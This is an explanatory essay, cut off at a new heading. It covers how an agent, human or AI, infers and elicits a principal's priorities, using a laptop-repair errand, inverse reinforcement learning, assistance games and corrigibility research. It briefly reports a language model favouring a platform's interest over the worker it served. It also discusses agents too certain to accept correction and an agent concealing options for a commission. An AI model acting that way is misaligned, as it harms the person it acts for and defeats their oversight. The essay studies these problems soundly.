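# Acting for principals whose preferences are only partly observed

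## Acting for someone whose priorities are not fully known

People often have to choose on somebody else's behalf. A broker sells a client's shares, a daughter arranges her father's care, and an AI system compares products online and places the order. The *agent* is the person, firm or AI system that chooses, and the *principal* is the person they choose for. An agent usually knows what the principal wants done, but may know much less about how she would trade one advantage against another, such as how much more she would pay to have something a day sooner or how long she would wait for a better chance that it works.

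Lawyers use "agent" and "principal" more narrowly. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, defines agency as requiring both sides' consent and the agent to act subject to the principal's control. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* compares this with the looser definition that the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave in 1976, in which one person engages another to perform a service and delegates some authority to decide. The looser definition suits this subject, which includes software. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an essay on AI agents in markets, uses "principal" for anyone who deploys such a system. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, an instruction for juries in US federal courts, allows for an unpaid agent, so a relative who runs an errand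 can count.

### One errand and four options

Suppose a woman's laptop has died and she asks her nephew to get it repaired. (The example would work the same way with an AI assistant in his place.) He finds four repairers. She cares about the cost, the speed and the likelihood that the machine will work again. These are the *factors*, and the same three appear in the legal duty of "best execution", which governs how investment firms carry out clients' orders. The nephew scores each repairer out of 10 on each factor. A higher score is always better, so a high cost score means a cheap repair.

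| Option | Cost | Speed | Likelihood | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheap workshop with a long queue | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6.00 |
| B: same-day service | 2 | 10 | 6 | 6.00 |
| C: established shop | 5 | 5 | 9 | 6.33 |
| D: another shop much like C | 4 | 5 | 8 | 5.67 |

He can rule out D before he knows anything about his aunt's priorities, because C is cheaper, just as fast and more likely to succeed. An option is *dominated* when another is at least as good on every factor and better on at least one, so C dominates D. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that a delegator weighing cost, speed and the risk of failure should end up with an option that no other attainable option dominates. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, words the test more strictly, referring to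 options that are less desirable across all criteria. Taken literally, that wording would not rule out D, which ties with C on speed. The looser test is the usual one, and it is safe here.

Dominance takes the nephew no further, because each of the other three beats the remaining two on something. To choose among them he needs his aunt's *weights*. A weight expresses how much one factor counts against the others; the weights add up to 1, and together they make up her priorities. In the simplest model, the *utility* of an option, meaning its value to her, is the weighted sum of its scores:

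utility = (w₁ × cost score) + (w₂ × speed score) + (w₃ × likelihood score), where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1.

If only cost counts, w₁ is 1 and each option's utility is its cost score, so A wins with 10. If only speed counts, B wins with 10. C wins with 9 if only likelihood counts, and it also wins when all three count equally, by 6.33 to 6 and 6. D never wins. It ties with C at 5 points when only speed counts, but B beats both.

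Subtracting C's utility from A's gives 8w₁ − 3, so A beats C exactly when cost has a weight above 3/8. Likewise, B beats C exactly when speed has a weight above 3/8. If neither does, C is best. If both do, the heavier of the two decides between A and B. The nephew therefore needs to know only which side of these dividing lines his aunt falls on, not her three exact weights. Her remark "I'd like it cheap, but I do need it back" could put her on either side.

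*Regret* measures how much worse off a wrong guess leaves her. It is the utility of the best available option minus the utility of the option chosen, under given weights. If only cost counts and the nephew picks C, her regret is 10 − 5 = 5 points. If he picks B, it is 8. If all three factors count equally and he picks A, it is a third of a point, which she would hardly notice. Subtracting scores is legitimate because, as the Government Analysis Function explains, they sit on a scale with an arbitrary zero, where differences between totals are meaningful but ratios are not. A score of 10 therefore does not mean that an option is "twice as good" as one with 5.

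The weighted sum is valid only if the rate at which the principal would trade any two factors does not depend on the level of a third. The aunt breaks this condition if she would pay for speed only when the repair is likely to work. According to the same guide, the answer "it depends" is a sign that the condition fails. The guide also keeps cost out of the weights and compares it with the benefits at the end, so that the results fit with the government's other methods of appraisal. A private errand has no such methods to fit, so cost can be weighted with the other factors. The weighted sum is a simplification, and some doubt that people carry weights of this kind at all, but it makes disagreements easy to see.

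### Other ways for an errand to go wrong

Shahidi and colleagues write that people want agents who are capable, knowledgeable and faithful. The nephew could fall short on any of these. If workshop A pays him a commission, he may send the laptop there whatever his aunt wants. If he knows she wants the cheapest repair but misreads a price list, he may choose workshop B. In the third case, the only one considered here, he is honest and careful but does not know how she weighs money against time.

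Most of the economics of principals and agents is about keeping the agent faithful. Shahidi and colleagues describe the standard problem as designing contracts that stop a self-interested agent from shirking, when the principal's preferences are already known. In a typical case from *Delegation without Priors* (2026), a company's headquarters does not know how strongly a division manager wants to build an empire, but must decide how much freedom to give him. The law addresses the same danger by forbidding an agent to take bribes, deal with the principal on behalf of an opposing party, or compete with the principal. DeMott classes these prohibitions as duties of loyalty, separate from duties of performance such as care and competence.

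An agent can try to do what its principal wants and still be wrong about what that is. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) imagines an assistant who believes his employer likes apples and goes out to buy some, but the employer prefers oranges. Christiano calls this assistant aligned because he is trying to do what the employer wants. He uses the word to describe motives, not knowledge or ability, so knowing the employer better would make the assistant better at his job but no more aligned.

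One set of experiments separates the three failures fairly cleanly. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, a paper on taxation when AI agents make people's working decisions, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had five language models choose weekly hours for an imaginary worker. Each option listed after-tax income, unmet need, fatigue and a score that combined them. When told to act as a personal assistant and pick the highest score, the models did so in all 450 runs. The researchers then added a platform's interest in more completed work. Claude still picked the top score in 711 of 720 runs, but GPT-mini did so in only 513, and in 196 of the others it gave the worker longer hours. The models were shown the worker's scores throughout, so the difference can be explained by the platform's interest but not by ignorance of her priorities.

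In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues varied what the models could see. When shown the scores, the models named the right top option in 89 of 89 valid answers. When shown only the formula for the score, they did so in 26 of 90. The formula fully specifies the priorities, so the misses were errors in applying it. Claude was right all 18 times with the formula, while the other four models were right in 8 of 72 answers. When shown only the raw figures for income, need and fatigue, the models were right in 3 of 89. They could not have worked out the right answer from those figures, because it depended on weights that the researchers had chosen and withheld. The aunt's errand presents the same problem, although her weights, unlike the researchers', presumably reflect her life.

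Outside a laboratory, these failures can occur together. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent may misunderstand its user and serve a third party at the same time. If the laptop goes to workshop A, the aunt cannot tell from that fact alone whether her nephew took a commission, misread a price or misjudged her priorities. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) separately models the principal's uncertainty about an AI agent's beliefs, values and capabilities, since each affects whether to delegate the task.

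### Why the weights stay hidden

Economists and legal scholars have long held that nobody, the aunt included, can say in full what they want. The ideal would be a complete contract, which specifies what the agent should do in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons why people do not write such contracts. They cannot foresee every situation, and thinking the situations through and writing them down takes effort that may not be worth it. Some conditions are hard to describe clearly, or nobody could check afterwards whether they held. People also sometimes leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather decide then. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The paper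 argues that the same holds for the reward functions from which AI systems learn. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the point to language models, for which a complete contract would have to cover every pairing of input and output.

An agent can fill many of these gaps with common sense. A casebook on Open Casebook, a site for law teaching materials, gives the example of someone asking a friend to repair a car's brakes. The person asking need not specify which socket to use or which way to turn it, and has plainly not authorised the friend to set up a laboratory for new braking technology. Common sense rules out what no ordinary person would mean, but it gives little help in judging how the principal weighs competing priorities, since a slow, cheap repair and a fast, expensive one are both ordinary things to want.

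It also doesn't help much if the aunt says that money matters to her, because the weight a criterion deserves depends on the range of outcomes available. If the most expensive repairer charges only five pounds more than the cheapest, cost should hardly count in this choice, however careful she is with money in general. The Government Analysis Function says beginners commonly make the mistake of asking people how important a criterion is by its name alone. It recommends asking about the "swing" instead, which few people describe without being asked. Here, the swing question is how much the aunt would care about moving from the worst price on offer to the best, compared with moving from the slowest repair to the fastest.

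Principals do volunteer some useful information about their preferences. Shahidi and colleagues report a study in which people who do paid online tasks described what they like. One wanted puzzles and refused anything that took over 30 minutes, paid under $10 an hour or involved recording audio. A language model could easily rank new tasks from that description. However, the worker mostly supplied cut-offs, which rule tasks out but do not settle whether 25 minutes at $14 an hour is better than 10 minutes at $11. That depends on how much weight the worker gives to time and pay. The same essay treats the seller of a house as an easy case, because her agent needs to understand only how she trades price against speed. This is one number, where a buyer's agent would need many, but the seller's agent still has to find it out.

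Past choices are another source of evidence, but there are often few of them. People buy a house perhaps once in ten years. Suppose the aunt has had one laptop repaired before, and chose C from offers just like A, B and C. If she made no mistake, neither cost nor speed had a weight above 3/8, so the weight of likelihood could be anywhere between 1/4 and 1. That one choice rules out many possible weights but leaves a very wide range, and the best choice among new repairers with different scores might depend on where in that range her weight lies.

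The priorities behind an old choice may also have changed. The aunt cares about speed when she has a deadline on Friday, but a month later, with a borrowed machine on her desk, she would rather save the money. An agent with an accurate record of what she wanted then can still be wrong about what she wants now. The law lets a principal give an agent new instructions partway through, even when doing so breaches a contract between them, and DeMott remarks that agency law respects such changes of mind more than other bodies of law may.

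### Reasonable, or best for her

It is easy to confuse whether the nephew's choice was reasonable, given what he knew when he made it, with whether it was the best choice for this particular aunt. Regret measures only the second, and computing it requires her true weights.

The answers can differ in both directions. Suppose his aunt once complained at length about a botched repair, so he picks C for its record, but this time she cares only about cost. He chose reasonably, yet she is 5 points worse off than she could have been. Now suppose he picks A because the workshop pays him, and she happens to care only about cost. Her regret is zero, but nobody would say he had done right by her. DeMott notes that an agent who takes a bribe is legally liable even if the principal cannot show any harm. D fails on both counts. It leaves her at least 0.625 points short of the best option whatever the weights,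 and the nephew could have known from the scores alone that something better was available.

Courts often have to judge an agent by the information it had. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed that she wants it to act that way. A judge can assess that belief without learning the principal's true weights. Showing that C was best for the aunt would require establishing her true weights, which her nephew could not see.

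### Five views of what the agent should do

The nephew's difficulty has five main answers. He can treat his aunt's earlier choices as evidence of her weights, which economists call *revealed preference*, work out which weights are probable, and pick the repairer that does best given those probabilities. He can ask her, relying on *stated preference*, whenever her answer is likely to improve the choice enough to justify the trouble of asking. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares these two kinds of evidence for an AI agent that has to learn a person's attitude to risk. He can leave the weights unsettled and look for an option that is tolerable whatever they are. He can follow rules of conduct, such as loyalty, due care and obedience to instructions, and be judged on how he chose rather than on whether he found her ideal option. Or he can doubt that she has settled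 weights to discover, since she may only work out what a day's delay is worth to her when somebody shows her the four offers.

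## Learning the priorities from past choices

The nephew can treat his aunt's past choices as evidence of what she wants. The best argument for doing so is that people often make trade-offs they can't explain. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving. Few drivers could write down exactly how to balance their aims, but they can show it by driving. Similarly, the aunt may be unable to say how many pounds she would pay to avoid a day's delay, but she has made that trade-off every time she paid for next-day delivery or decided against it.

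Learning her weights also helps the nephew more than copying her choices would. If she once used workshop A and it has since closed, he can't repeat her choice, but if he knows why she chose A, he can still score other repairers, including ones she has never heard of.

### From a choice to probable weights

Suppose that two years ago the aunt had to choose between two repairers with the same scores as A and B, and took the cheap, slow one, like A. The nephew can learn from this in four steps.

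He starts with a *prior*, the probabilities he gives to her possible weights before he considers the choice. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only two possibilities. Either she is cost-minded, with weights of 0.6 on cost, 0.2 on speed and 0.2 on likelihood, or she is speed-minded, with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. He thinks the two equally probable.

Next he needs a *choice model*, a rule for how probable each choice is for a person with given weights. The usual one is:

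probability of choosing option j = exp(βUⱼ) ÷ (the sum of exp(βUₖ) over all the options k)

Here Uⱼ is the utility of option j, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. People are more likely to choose better options, but they sometimes choose worse ones because they misread price lists or choose in a hurry. β (beta) describes how consistently a person chooses what is best for her. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she picks the best option almost every time.

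A cost-minded aunt gets 7.6 points from A and 4.4 from B. For a speed-minded aunt the two figures swap places. The probability that she takes A over B is then:

| β | If she is cost-minded | If she is speed-minded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Only differences in utility affect these probabilities, so adding the same number to every score leaves them unchanged. But if the nephew scored repairers out of 100 instead of 10, multiplying every score by ten, he would need a β a tenth as large to describe the same person.

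The third step is to apply Bayes' rule. He multiplies the prior probability of each set of weights by the probability of her actual choice under those weights, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives his *posterior belief*. With an even prior and β = 0.5, he now puts the probability that she is cost-minded at 0.83. The prior matters a good deal with so little evidence. If he had started out 80% sure that she was speed-minded, because most people he knows are, her choice of A would have raised the probability that she is cost-minded from 0.20 to only 0.55. A second choice of the same kind would have raised it to 0.86.

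Finally, he calculates each repairer's *expected utility*, the average of its utilities under the possible weights, with each utility counted in proportion to the posterior probability of those weights. With the even prior, A's expected utility is 7.06 points, C's is 5.80, D's is 5.07 and B's is 4.94, so he picks A.

Allowing for errors lets the method handle inconsistent choices. Suppose the aunt took A over B one year and B over A the next. If she never made mistakes, only weights that made her exactly indifferent could explain both choices. With β = 0.5, the two choices cancel out, and the nephew returns to the beliefs he held before seeing either one.

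### One choice and every possible weight

The aunt's weights could be any combination, not just one of two sets. Suppose the nephew starts by treating every combination as equally probable and assumes that she never makes mistakes. From her choice of A over B, he can infer only that cost has more weight than speed. This rules out half of the combinations, and the rest average 1/2 for cost, 1/6 for speed and 1/3 for likelihood. The average for likelihood is unchanged because A and B have the same score on it.

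At these average weights, A scores 7.33 and C scores 6.33. The nephew can use the averages because utility is a weighted sum, so an option's expected utility equals its utility at the average weights. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) prove more generally that an agent that will get no further evidence about the principal's priorities does best by acting as though the average of its belief were the truth.

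Before he considered her past choice, the nephew would have picked C, which is best if the three factors count equally. That one choice changes his answer to A, which is best for her with probability 23/32, or about 72%. In the remaining 9/32 of cases C is best, the same probability as before he looked at the evidence. Seeing her take A over B moved all of B's probability to A, but it gave him no information about whether she would like C better than either.

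If C is best, she loses one point on average, and three at worst, when he sends the laptop to A. His expected regret is therefore 9/32 of a point. That is fairly small for an agent with only one observation, but it depends on the even prior and on the aunt never making mistakes.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Picking a repairer is a single decision, but in driving or running a household, each action changes what a person can do next. AI researchers call inferring priorities from such behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a *reward function*, which scores what happens, and the system learns which actions earn the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the actions and works back to the reward function. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions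 that would make the observed behaviour optimal, then offers three algorithms for choosing among them. Two require knowing what the person would do in every situation. The third needs only a limited number of observed examples, which is usually all an agent has.

For Ng and Russell, the main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. They suggest choosing one that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. In the errand, a simple version of this rule would mislead the nephew. A's lead over B is 8 × (cost weight − speed weight), which is largest when cost has all the weight, so he would conclude from one cheap repair that his aunt cares only about money. The Bayesian method avoids this by giving a probability to every set of weights that fits. In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed a version with an explicit prior. It is harder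 to say whether observing more choices would eventually identify the true weights.

The agent may not need to learn the person's exact priorities. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the aunt's case. They prove that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the person it learned from, judged by her reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Similarly, the nephew only needs to know which side of the dividing lines his aunt's priorities fall on, though new repairers with different scores would move those lines.

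An agent that handles many tasks can also learn from its mistakes. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever the agent surprises her by doing worse than she would have, she shows it what she would have done. The agent aims to surprise her as few times as possible.

### When the principal knows that the agent is learning

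Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in observing people and inferring their rewards. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot may adopt the person's reward as its own. If it learns from watching someone in the morning that she wants coffee, it should bring her coffee rather than try to get coffee for itself. The second is that standard inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as if she were acting alone. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from her might make her coffee less efficiently in order to teach it, for example by showing it where the spare coffee is when she does not need any that day.

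They therefore describe the situation as a game with two players, now usually called an *assistance game*. Only the human knows the reward function, but both players know the initial probability of each possible reward function, and both can see the state of the world and each other's actions. Both receive the human's reward. The robot has no interests of its own, so the game leaves out conflicts of interest such as commissions. Because the players share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so the designer does not have to reward teaching or learning separately.

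An example from the paper shows why a principal might choose an option slightly worse than her best one. A woman can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot watches her and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if she made two staples with the robot watching, it would infer that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot can infer that she likes the two kinds about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

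An agent that took her choice at face value would conclude that she valued the two exactly equally, which is slightly wrong. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever the value she puts on a paperclip is between 41/92 and 51/92, and the robot interprets her choice accordingly. The right interpretation of a choice therefore depends on whether the person had an observer in mind when making it. The aunt took A two years ago with no thought of her nephew, so he can reasonably read it as a plain preference. That reading would be less safe if she had picked A in front of him yesterday.

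Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation. An algorithm playing the human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to navigate alone from a random starting point. When the simulated human went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, the robot learned little except where that spot was. The robot did better when the simulated human chose an informative route. This held across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, whether the grid had 3 features or 10. No people took part, so the experiment shows that teaching would help a robot of this kind, but not that real users would teach this way.

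They also varied how consistently the robot expected the human to behave, which corresponds to β. Regret was lowest at a middle value. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, but expecting perfection also limits what it can learn. In the errand example, an aunt with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and an aunt with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would both take A over B every time if they never made mistakes, so no number of such choices could tell them apart. With β = 0.5, the first takes A 83% of the time and the second only 60%, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how close the decision was.

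### Why an uncertain agent should accept correction

An agent that shares the principal's payoff has a reason to let her overrule it. Suppose the nephew has settled on A, as in the calculation with every possible weight, and tells his aunt before he sends the laptop off. She can let him go ahead or tell him to use C. If she makes no mistakes, she will object only when C is better for her, which has a probability of 9/32, and switching then gains her one point on average. Letting her decide is therefore worth 9/32 of a point, the same as the regret he expected, and she only has to reply. If A paid him a commission, he would have a reason not to tell her, because she might choose C.

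This argument requires him to be genuinely unsure. In the case with two sets of weights and β = 0.5, suppose he is 99% certain that his aunt is cost-minded, and she then takes B over A. Bayes' rule lowers his confidence only to 95%, so he attributes her choice to error and still thinks A is best for her. She would have to make that choice three times before he changed his mind, and if he had started at 100% certainty, she could never change it.

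*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows that an agent can be incorrigible, meaning impossible to correct, even when it starts out far less sure than this and the person makes no mistakes. In the paper's example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two, and each has one block left to place. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

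Suppose she wants the wide shape, but the robot initially gives that shape a probability of only 1/4. She puts her block at the side. A robot using plain inverse reinforcement learning assumes that someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this, and that someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. Her move therefore raises the probability of the wide shape from b to 2b/(1 + b), which here is 0.4. The tall shape is still more probable, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. If she put her own block on top instead, the robot would add one at the side and again complete the tall shape. She cannot get the wide shape with either move if b is below 1/3.

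Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is a robot that expects the person to signal her goal. It reasons that if she wanted the tall shape, she would have put her block on top to make that clear, so if she puts it at the side, she must want the wide shape. She can now get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. They prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy in what they call action-separable games, where each goal has its own signalling actions, the person loses nothing by signalling, and both parties are close to perfectly rational. Their tests were calculations on the block example.

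How well this works depends on whether the person is signalling. Suppose there really is a 1/4 chance that she wants the wide shape, and that she places her block without thinking about the robot. The plain robot always builds the tall shape and is right 3/4 of the time. The signal-reading robot is right whenever she wants the wide shape but only half the time when she wants the tall one, so it is right 5/8 of the time overall. If she does signal, it is always right, and the plain robot is still right only 3/4 of the time. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this worry. They reply that a robot that reads actions as signals responds more to the person, however accurate its model of her is, and so gives her more control. She does gain control, but it is of little use to her if she doesn't know how the robot will interpret her actions.

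### Learning over many errands

Finding the best strategies in an assistance game quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible priorities grows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the computation somewhat easier by proving that the robot can base its behaviour on the current situation and its current belief, without remembering everything that led to them. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows her own priorities. Their method also does not require her to be perfectly rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the human's best strategy again involved teaching, and she did better because the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

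These methods compute both players' strategies together, but nobody can make the aunt follow the strategy computed for her. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the two sides learn separately over many rounds. In each round the human sees what she currently wants and acts, and the assistant sees her action and responds. The paper compares the total reward with what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

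Their algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e of that amount, about 63%, minus a shortfall per round that becomes negligible as the rounds accumulate. Halving that shortfall takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the two sides agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of the human's actions to strategies for the assistant. They also prove that, if a widely held assumption in computer science is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every game. Both results concern the worst case, so a particular pair could do much better than 63%.

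The guarantee rests on assumptions that would be hard to meet in practice. The human's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. She has to follow a learning algorithm too. And the assistant sees the reward after every round, as if the nephew found out after each repair how many points it had been worth to his aunt. With that information, he hardly needs to infer her weights. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' assistant has no beliefs about priorities. For each action the human might take, it keeps track of which of its responses have led to high rewards. Their result therefore shows that two parties can develop a workable code, but we can conclude much less from it about whether one can discover what the other cares about.

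### What the wording of a request reveals

An instruction is also a kind of choice, because there are many ways to say the same thing. "Take it to the cheap place" and "take it to the place by the station" might both send the nephew to workshop A, but the first suggests that price is the reason.

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, build this into a model of someone booking flights. Suppose a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be an expensive one. Judging by the flight alone, an agent might conclude that she likes expensive flights. Her words suggest that she cares about the airline and leave open whether she would rather pay less. Lin and colleagues assume that people choose their words partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe what they want in general:

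probability of the words, given her weights = α × (probability of using them to point out the flight she wants) + (1 − α) × (probability of using them to describe her weights)

The number α (alpha) sets how much the speaker is thinking of the present booking. The first part also uses the choice model with β, because the flight she wants depends on her weights. The agent then applies Bayes' rule to her words, as the nephew applied it to his aunt's choice of repairer, and carries its updated belief to the next booking.

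To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired up paid online workers. One worker in each pair received a hidden set of weights on eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops, and the other had to book flights for the first. The pairs produced 2,568 messages over 813 games. The researchers gave the model messages from some of these games and checked how often its estimated weights picked the right flight from three new options. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time. The model was right 52.8% of the time using only the flights that the messages referred to, 57.8% using only what the messages said about preferences, and 59.1% using both with α = 0.5. For comparison, a system given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the rest would score 60.2%.

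Most of the benefit came from the wording, and adding the flights improved on it by only 1.3 percentage points. The flights became relatively more useful as a game went on, because people tended to repeat the same few striking preferences, while each new flight they picked carried some information about every feature. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the test used the 91 games in which the pairs had communicated best. The workers were also acting out preferences that the researchers had assigned, and people may talk differently about their own. Researchers have since tried large language models on similar flight tasks.

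Even workers who tried to describe everything they wanted left it unclear how they would trade one feature against another. Shorter requests could also leave it unclear whether a feature was a preference at all. Someone who says she likes the cheap JetBlue flight may prefer JetBlue in general, or she may have named the airline only to identify the flight. Lin and colleagues calculate that if their model always chose correctly between relying on the wording and relying on the flight, its accuracy would rise to 62.9%. They suggest that a future system could use its remaining uncertainty to decide when to ask.

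## Asking the principal

Suppose the nephew knows only that his aunt once chose A over B, and that she never makes mistakes. Watching her make the same choice ten more times would teach him nothing, and the probability that C is best for her would stay at 9/32. If he shows her A and C and asks which she wants, he will learn which option is best for her. Her past choices cover only the comparisons she happened to face, but he can ask about the one he needs for the errand.

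Another reason for him to ask is that the priorities are hers to set. If she tells him to choose the cheapest repair, she has given him an instruction as well as evidence about her weights, and he has good reason to follow it even if her old receipts show that she usually pays for quality. Asking also tells him what she wants today, which may differ from what she wanted in the past.

### Five kinds of question

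To ask her questions, he needs real quantities rather than scores. Suppose one point of the cost score stands for £10, one point of speed for a day, and one point of likelihood for ten percentage points. A charges £60, takes eight days and has a 60% chance of success. B charges £140, finishes the same day and also has a 60% chance. C charges £110, takes five days and has a 90% chance.

| Format | Sample question | What he gets |
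|---|---|---|
| Free instructions | "What should I bear in mind when I choose a repairer?" | Her reasons and limits, in her own words |
| Direct rating | "From 0 to 100, how important is cost?" | A number with no fixed meaning |
| Swing weighting | "Prices run from £140 down to £60, waits from eight days to none, and chances of success from 60% to 90%. Which improvement matters most? If that one counts as 100, what do the others count as?" | Weights that hold for these ranges |
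| Trade-off question | "A charges £60, takes eight days and has a 60% chance. What is the most you would pay for five days and a 90% chance?" | A rate of exchange |
| Choice-based conjoint analysis | "Would you take £80, six days and 70%, or £120, two days and 80%?", followed by a dozen similar choices | Choices to analyse with a choice model |

Free-form instructions are the easiest for her to give, and she can use them to mention something he left off his list, such as a workshop that once lost her charger. They seldom include how much of one thing she would give up for another. Ellis and Huang's experiment compares such instructions with choices.

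A direct rating of importance, like a remark that money matters to the aunt, leaves out the range of prices, so the agent can't use it even though it looks more precise. Suppose the aunt says that cost and speed are equally important. If she is thinking of the actual offers, which differ by £80 and eight days, a day is worth £10 to her. If she imagines prices between £60 and £65 and the same eight-day difference, a day is worth about 60p.

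People don't seem to correct for this by themselves, even when they see the ranges. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested three ways of asking for weights and found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, explains that the task used job offers that differed by $10,000 in salary and by either 10 or 20 days in holidays. Doubling the holiday range did not raise the importance of holidays relative to salary. Someone who called the salary and holiday ranges equally important both times would be valuing a day off at $1,000 when the holidays differed by 10 days and at $500 when they differed by 20.

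Swing weighting asks people how much each factor matters over the range from the worst available option to the best. Edwards and Barron's *SMARTS and SMARTER* (1994) made it part of a deliberately simple method of measuring utility. The British government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) sets out the steps. The analyst rescales each factor so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 100, then asks which swing from worst to best matters most. That swing gets a weight of 100, and people judge the others against it.

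Suppose the aunt gives 100 to the swing in cost, 60 to likelihood and 40 to speed. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On the rescaled factors, C gets 56.25 points, A gets 50, D gets 40 and B gets 20, so C is best for her. If the nephew applied the same weights to his original scores out of 10, A would beat C by 7.2 to 6.2. That would be a mistake, because the four repairers' likelihood scores run only from 6 to 9, and her 60 was for that whole difference. On the original scale, her answers amount to a cost weight of 1/3, which is below the dividing line of 3/8.

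*Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976) describes how a decision maker can work through such trade-offs systematically. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for getting less of another. If the aunt would pay up to £120 for the faster and more reliable repair in the table, then six points of cost balance three points of speed plus three of likelihood, so 6w₁ = 3(1 − w₁) and w₁ is again 1/3. Any answer above £110, C's price, favours C, and any answer below it favours A.

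Fischer's participants adjusted more to the range when they answered swing or trade-off questions, though Baron notes that some insensitivity remained even with trade-offs.

In choice-based conjoint analysis, the aunt picks between made-up repairers instead of giving numbers, and the nephew infers her weights with the same kind of choice model he used on her past choice. Choosing is more familiar than putting figures on trade-offs, but it takes more questions. One survey asked each car buyer to make 15 choices among three vehicles, which is more than most people would make for a laptop repair. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) reuses that survey's data to study how software can learn a new user's preferences.

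### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is how much the agent expects an answer to improve its choice, before subtracting the cost of asking:

value of a question = (expected utility of the best choice after the answer, averaged over the possible answers) − (expected utility of the best choice now)

Assuming an even prior and no mistakes on her part, only A and C remain candidates after the nephew sees her choose A over B. He therefore only needs to find out whether her weight on cost is above 3/8.

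If he acts now, he picks A and expects 7.33 points. If he asks, he expects 7.66 when she favours A and 7.50 when she favours C, for an average of 7.61 weighted by the probability of each answer. Asking therefore gains 9/32 of a point, or about 0.28, the same as letting her overrule him. He should ask only if the interruption takes away less than that.

Utility points are hard to compare with an interruption, so he may want to convert them into money. Cost has an average weight of 1/2 in his present belief, so 0.28 utility points are worth about 0.56 points of cost, or roughly £5.60. She would normally pay less than that to avoid answering a text message, but she would pay more to avoid stepping out of a job interview to take his call.

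An answer can be informative and still have no value. Suppose he asks whether she would rather have the laptop a day sooner or have a ten-point better chance of success. If she chooses the day, A leads C by 1.89 points on average, and if she chooses the better chance, A still leads by 0.56. He would learn something about her preferences but send the laptop to A either way.

The value of asking also depends on what he already knows. Before he learned about her past choice, he would have picked C, and finding out which repairer was best for her would have been worth 1.28 points. Learning that she once chose A over B was worth 1 point of that, which leaves 0.28 for asking her. A stranger running the same errand therefore has much more reason to ask than a relative who has watched her shop.

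### Testing rules for when to ask

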